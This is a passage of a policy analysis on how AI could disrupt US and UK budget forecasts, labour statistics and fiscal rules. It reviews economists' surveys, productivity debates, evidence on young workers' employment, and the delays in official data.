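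Choosing the statistic for the trigger is the difficult part. A trigger based on unemployment, like the extended-benefit rule, would miss people who stop looking for work. The share of adults who work would reflect their leaving, but it also falls as the population ages, so the law would have to adjust for age.

A trigger based on the labour share could go off too easily or too late, depending on the threshold. If Congress set the threshold at 0.57, just below the Trustees' figure of 0.580 for 2025, ordinary fluctuations or a data revision could set it off even if AI had no effect. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which uses a slightly different measure, the share falls from 0.60 to about 0.45 by 2030. A trigger at 0.50 would not go off until two-thirds of that fall had happened.

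The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger does. If an ordinary recession set off a retraining programme by mistake, the programme would still help people who had lost their jobs. A trigger that had the government buy shares with borrowed money would be riskier. Dynan and colleagues warn that if budget projections counted the expected returns without allowing for the risk, the budget would appear healthier than it was, and lawmakers might spend the difference.

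Gaming is a larger worry for any rule that depends on the cause of a layoff. Elmendorf, who co-wrote the paper, told The Center Square that efforts to determine why people lost their jobs are "generally not very successful". A Senate bill that would make companies report AI-related layoffs has been stuck in committee since November 2025. If benefits depended on such reports, workers would want their employers to blame AI, while employers that sell AI or fear a tax on it would prefer to blame something else.

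### Programmes that help in any scenario

Elmendorf would start by offering training and job placement to people who lost their jobs for any reason. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022. In its last full year before that, the programme received $633.6 million and served 107,454 workers, about $5,900 each. Helping 3 million people at that rate would cost about $18 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the average annual deficit CBO projects for the coming decade. The cost would probably be higher, since a programme that grew nearly thirtyfold would struggle to find enough good teachers and would train many people for the same few occupations.

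A small working programme can grow faster than one Congress has to create during a crisis. Unemployment insurance already exists, but Dynan and colleagues write that it needs modernising. Better administrative systems could let it handle more people with fewer errors and less fraud than in the pandemic recession.

Most ways of spending more face objections. Longer unemployment benefits reduce the urgency of looking for work, and people search harder as their payments near the end. Wage insurance pays two people in identical jobs differently because one used to earn more. It may also discourage people from holding out for better pay, although the studies Dynan and colleagues cite found higher employment in the short run and little difference in earnings in the long run. As a share of GDP, the US spends less than a fifth of the rich-country average on training and job services, so it could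 spend much more without exceeding that average.

### Newer baselines, bigger margins and stress tests

Agencies could publish baselines more often. Quarterly updates from CBO would have brought the Iran conflict and the newer tariff evidence into the 2026 projections within months. They would help much less in detecting a new productivity trend, which forecasters are slow to recognise however often they publish. They would also give legislators several baselines a year to choose from, and a bill's sponsor would want the one that made it look cheapest. Britain, by contrast, now formally tests its main budget rule against only one forecast a year, so that ministers don't have to change taxes every time the forecast changes.

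A bigger margin would protect against forecast errors of any kind, including those caused by AI, but it is expensive. The OBR estimates that the British government would need a surplus of about £25 billion in 2029–30 for a 60 percent chance of meeting its mandate, and £50 billion for a 70 percent chance. Raising the margin from the current £15 billion to £50 billion would take £35 billion a year in tax rises or spending cuts, more than the tax rises of November 2025, to guard against something that may not happen. Chancellors since 2010 have kept a larger margin than the current one, averaging nearly £30 billion.

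Legislatures could also require agencies to run a severe AI scenario through the budget every year. The OBR already has a duty to analyse risks. Its October outlook worked through two detailed scenarios for energy prices, but it treated AI only as a risk to productivity, and its latest displacement scenario dates from March. An annual AI scenario would add little work compared with most of the other remedies. Readers might ignore a scenario with no probability attached, or politicians might quarrel over which scenario to run, picking a boom to justify a tax cut or a collapse to justify a spending cut. Legislatures could limit this by fixing the assumptions in advance and always requiring one scenario in which AI raises growth and one in which it mainly moves income from wages to profits.

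The exercise would have to model the legal formulas as well as the economy to be useful. An analyst who raised TFP growth to 3 percent but kept Medicare spending fixed would report a healthier budget and miss that the law was holding down hospital fees.

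## What expert forecasts and current data say about a break under way

How much a government should spend to prepare for an AI-driven break depends on how likely the break is and whether it has already started. Surveys of forecasters give a rough idea of the odds. Data on jobs and productivity should show the start of a break, but perhaps late.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent about eight hours on the questions on average, and the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

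The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals, clerical workers and every freelance software engineer. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

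The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. The "overall" columns reflect each person's own view of how AI will develop, and the other columns assume the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2025–29, overall (percent) | 2025–29, rapid (percent) | 2045–49, overall (percent) | 2045–49, rapid (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
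| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The overall forecasts look ordinary, but they are higher than the official ones. CBO projects growth of 1.8 percent a year after 2026. Ten years of 2.5 percent growth would leave output about 7 percent above CBO's projection.

The gap is wider for labour force participation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that economists expect 58 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. CBO projects 62.2 percent, a difference of more than 11 million people. AI explains only part of this gap, because economists expect 59.2 percent participation even in the slow scenario, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

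In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects labor force participation to fall to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, and attributes about half of the decline to AI. Growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario would match growth in the 1990s. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario has growth of 15 percent by 2030, even though AI does only 30 percent of paid work. The two results are partly compatible because the survey specified what AI could do and left respondents to estimate how much of it firms would use, while the Anthropic Institute assumed a level of use.

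Economists who expected little change pointed out that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Karger and colleagues found that forecasts for 2050 differed mostly because people disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If so, the release of a better model should change few of these forecasts, but evidence that firms were reorganising around AI might change many.

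The medians also leave out a wide range of possible outcomes. Averaging the economists' individual probability ranges gives a one-in-ten chance that growth will exceed 4.6 percent a year over 2025–29. Five years at that rate would leave output about 13 percent above a path of 2 percent growth, more than the 10 percent that would count as a discontinuity. An average, unlike a median, is sensitive to a few extreme views, and not all such growth would come from AI. But CBO's central path does not reflect this risk.

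Only about 3 percent of the economists and AI specialists invited completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but people willing to spend eight hours on AI questions may think AI matters more than their colleagues do, and the adjustment can't correct for that.

The odds economists gave the slow scenario also look too high now, at least for software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this at up to 27 hours for the best public models, on tasks with checkable answers. This doesn't rule out the slow scenario, because freelance jobs are messier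 than test tasks and the scenarios also cover robots and research. If it were ruled out and the economists' other odds kept their proportions, the chance of the rapid scenario would rise from 14 to 23 percent.

### How good the forecasts have been

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent in September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium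 Prize problems until about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Other reviews of forecasts found smaller errors. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, against an actual 40.7, although the forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the aggressive scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also wrote the scenario, later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Progress has therefore been faster than most people expected but slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

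The same forecasters may still be right about GDP. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Gains in AI test scores affect GDP only if firms give AI real tasks, those tasks make up a large share of the economy, and the savings are large.

Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7 percent, more than 40 percent higher. If AI saves 30 percent of the labour on those tasks and labour accounts for 60 percent of costs, the forecast share would raise output by about 0.7 percent and the actual share by about 1.0 percent. The resulting error in GDP is only about 0.3 percent, too small to detect in the data. Errors like this will matter more as AI takes on more of the economy's work.

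### What explains faster productivity

US labour productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubts that AI is responsible. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. Firms have since let their workforces shrink, he says, which has raised output per hour without any new technology.

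Luck points out that output has grown about as fast as before 2020, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up. But steady output growth with slower growth in labour input would also appear if AI were replacing workers. Standard growth accounting would count the change as about 0.8 points of extra TFP growth, and the totals can't show whether the missing workers were surplus or software now does their jobs.

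The industry figures separate the two explanations better. Industries that had kept the most extra workers through 2021 slowed their hiring or cut hours the most afterwards. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries did so, or which became more productive. A San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and equipment also shows TFP growing by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, though one year of that measure is weak evidence. The industry results are stronger, but they end in 2024, so they can't rule out an effect from the AI systems that firms have adopted since.

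Luck warns that mistaking a temporary gain for a lasting one could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years. By CBO's rule of thumb, each 0.1 points of annual productivity growth changes borrowing by about $300 billion, so his figure requires projected growth to be too high by more than 0.7 points a year. CBO probably hasn't built in that much, since it assumes AI adds only 0.1 points. If CBO counted each of the past 25 years equally, four years of growth 1.1 points above normal would raise its trend by less than 0.2 points. If both the AI assumption and the higher trend proved wrong, they would add roughly $800 billion to borrowing, which is still more than any of CBO's four worse economic scenarios would add.

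Firms can release surplus workers only once, so if Luck is right, productivity growth should fall back when hiring recovers. Several more years of productivity growth above 2 percent, with hours also growing, would be strong evidence against his explanation.

Carollo and colleagues also doubt that AI explains the recent pickup. But they expect large and lasting productivity gains from AI eventually, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come. They find that rising prices for data-centre inputs and software have already added to overall inflation. A forecaster who expected AI to lower inflation by cutting firms' costs would have been wrong about the first few years.

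### Young workers and customer service

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that AI may already be changing employment. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

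Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6 percent overall in the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do the work.

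The finding drew immediate objections. Economists at Google blamed the gap on higher interest rates, and others blamed it on overhiring by technology firms, according to Fortune (2026). These explanations fit less well now, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

Young people in AI-exposed jobs have clearly fallen behind, but nobody yet knows how much of the gap AI caused. Accounting for workers' education shrinks the gap, although education may be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces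 that difference mostly to the education, health care and public administration sectors. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

Customer service shows a larger fall across all ages. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. That is about a sixth of the jobs that BLS expects all office and administrative occupations to lose in ten years. Oregon projects that its customer service jobs will fall by only 6 percent over a decade. Calls moving abroad and older kinds of self-service may also have contributed to the fall, and one year of data may not show a trend.

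BLS had earlier identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, as likely to be affected by AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2 percent in the same year, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Without medical secretaries, the fall was 1.6 percent. Excluding the one occupation that grew quickly makes the result look worse, but it is reasonable because the number of medical secretaries is growing with the health industry.

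### Why organisations might set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they also expect people and organisations to limit how fast that happens. In their example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Speeding up the trials would require changing rules and institutions.

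Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and those where it can't. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

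Such limits should be easiest to overcome in software, because programs are easier to check than most work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which AI agents helped teams write more code but not ship more software, because people still had to review the code. Suppose a feature takes six hours to write and four to review. If AI writes the code instantly, the team can finish a feature 2.5 times as fast, in four hours instead of ten. But if its reviewers were already working full time, the team finishes no more features than before. Output rises only when the people who used to write code start reviewing it, or when AI can do some of the reviewing.

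### Why cognitive work might change quickly

People who expect rapid automation would answer that these bottlenecks are mostly work that AI may also learn to do. Reviewing code, preparing a trial application and planning a reorganisation are all cognitive tasks. A new company can also build its operations around AI from the start, without reorganising existing departments.

Kinniment and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in the year between two editions of BLS's projections, from 27 hours to nearly seven working weeks.

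AI may also be speeding up its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, less than a year away.

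Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, and METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even an accurate estimate would describe progress inside an AI company, which has unusually good reasons and means to use AI. An insurance company or hospital would probably change more slowly.

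Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of the analysis and writing he did there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, but that it couldn't brief the president, testify to Congress or persuade other officials, which made up most of his work as chair.

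If Furman is right, an exposure score based on an occupation's title will often be misleading, because two economists with the same training can do very different work. He was also describing what AI could do, and he treats whether the government should replace the staff as a separate question. An employer may keep junior analysts because it will need experienced ones in ten years.

Both sides predict small effects on national statistics for now, so the small effects seen so far can't settle the argument. Those who emphasise organisations better explain why GDP has barely responded even though AI has advanced so much. Their argument would be much weaker if firms began to trust AI with work that is hard to check.

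### Why official data would show a break late

Suppose AI started replacing office workers quickly in January 2027. The table shows when the main US statistics would first reflect it, if agencies kept to their recent timetables.

| Statistic | When it would first cover January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Weekly claims for unemployment benefits | January 2027 |
| Monthly payroll survey | February 2027, with a final correction in early 2028 |
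| Jobs by detailed occupation | May 2028 |
| BLS ten-year projections that start from 2027 | August 2028 |
| Productivity by industry | By mid-2029 |

Early figures also change. BLS checks its monthly payroll survey once a year against employers' tax filings. The latest check cut estimated job growth between April 2025 and March 2026 from 273,000 to 194,000, according to Wallace in *What to expect from Friday's jobs report*. The cut was nearly 30 percent of the estimated growth, but only about 0.05 percent of all jobs. Errors this small hardly matter for detecting a recession, but they are as large as the AI effects that researchers are looking for. Forecasters who wait for several years of revised data adjust their trend only gradually.

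Government surveys also have too few respondents, or collect too little detail, to track groups such as young accountants each month. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations hold 3 percent of all jobs. A 19 percent shortfall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.6 percent, which more hiring elsewhere could easily hide.

Occupational codes cause another delay. ADP classifies workers using the official 2010 list, and one of the main measures of AI exposure uses the 2018 list, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to translate between them. About 30 percent of the records had no job title, and they filled in what they could from the same person's other records. Both lists are older than ChatGPT, so someone whose job in 2027 is to supervise AI agents that settle insurance claims might still appear as a claims adjuster. The data would then show a steady occupation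 even though almost all of the work had changed.

Output is hard to measure when AI changes how long a service takes. Suppose a law firm reviews a contract in 20 hours at $500 an hour and charges $10,000. With AI, the review takes five hours and costs $2,500. If statisticians measure the price of legal work by the hourly rate, they find no change in price and record a 75 percent fall in output. Recorded output per hour stays the same, although the lawyers' real productivity has quadrupled.

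Brookings described two versions of this problem with earlier digital technology. Price indexes can miss improvements in quality, and GDP leaves out most of the value of free services such as internet searches. But mismeasurement is also an easy excuse when gains don't appear. NBER's *Is the US Productivity Slowdown a Mirage?* describes how the economist Chad Syverson tested whether it explained the earlier slowdown in productivity. If companies were paying workers to make valuable things that sold for too little, national income should exceed GDP because of unusually high pay. Income did exceed GDP, but the gap appeared before the slowdown and came from profits. Claims that AI's gains are hidden should have to pass a similar test.

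### The indicators that would move first

Firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, so a gap in young workers' employment between jobs more and less exposed to AI may be a good early sign of a break. The *Canaries Dashboard*, part of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), tracks this gap every month. Young people's hiring also falls early in ordinary downturns, but comparing exposed with less exposed jobs removes some of that effect. If the gap spread to workers in their late twenties, and then to experienced staff, that would be much stronger evidence than a wider gap among the youngest.

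Data on claims for unemployment benefits arrive fastest but could miss this kind of change entirely, because a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim, and neither can someone who gives up looking after their benefits run out. Claims were running at only 206,000 a week in early September, Wallace reports. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. It fell to 4.1 percent in July, even though the economy lost an estimated 23,000 jobs that month, because people left the labour force.

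Job openings should change before employment does. The Daily Herald reported that Goldman Sachs economists found openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in the occupations where AI is most likely to replace people, and had fallen more gradually elsewhere. But data on openings are noisier than payroll records, partly because AI makes it easy for employers to post vacancies they don't intend to fill.

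Luck's industry comparison would be a good test of whether AI is raising productivity. If, in data for 2025 and 2026, AI exposure began to predict which industries were producing more per hour, his explanation would need revising. Those figures will take a year or more to arrive. Meanwhile, businesses' reports of which tasks they have handed to AI would help show whether AI use was spreading beyond work that is easy to check.

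The AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would expand federal data collection on AI and require a yearly report on AI's effects on the workforce, according to CSIS. Luck argues that better statistics would cost little compared with forecasting errors worth trillions of dollars, particularly since the federal statistical system is deteriorating. The wider collection would probably help more than the report, which would appear no more often than BLS's projections do. Timing also matters, because a survey that starts in 2028 can't recover what firms were doing before AI spread.
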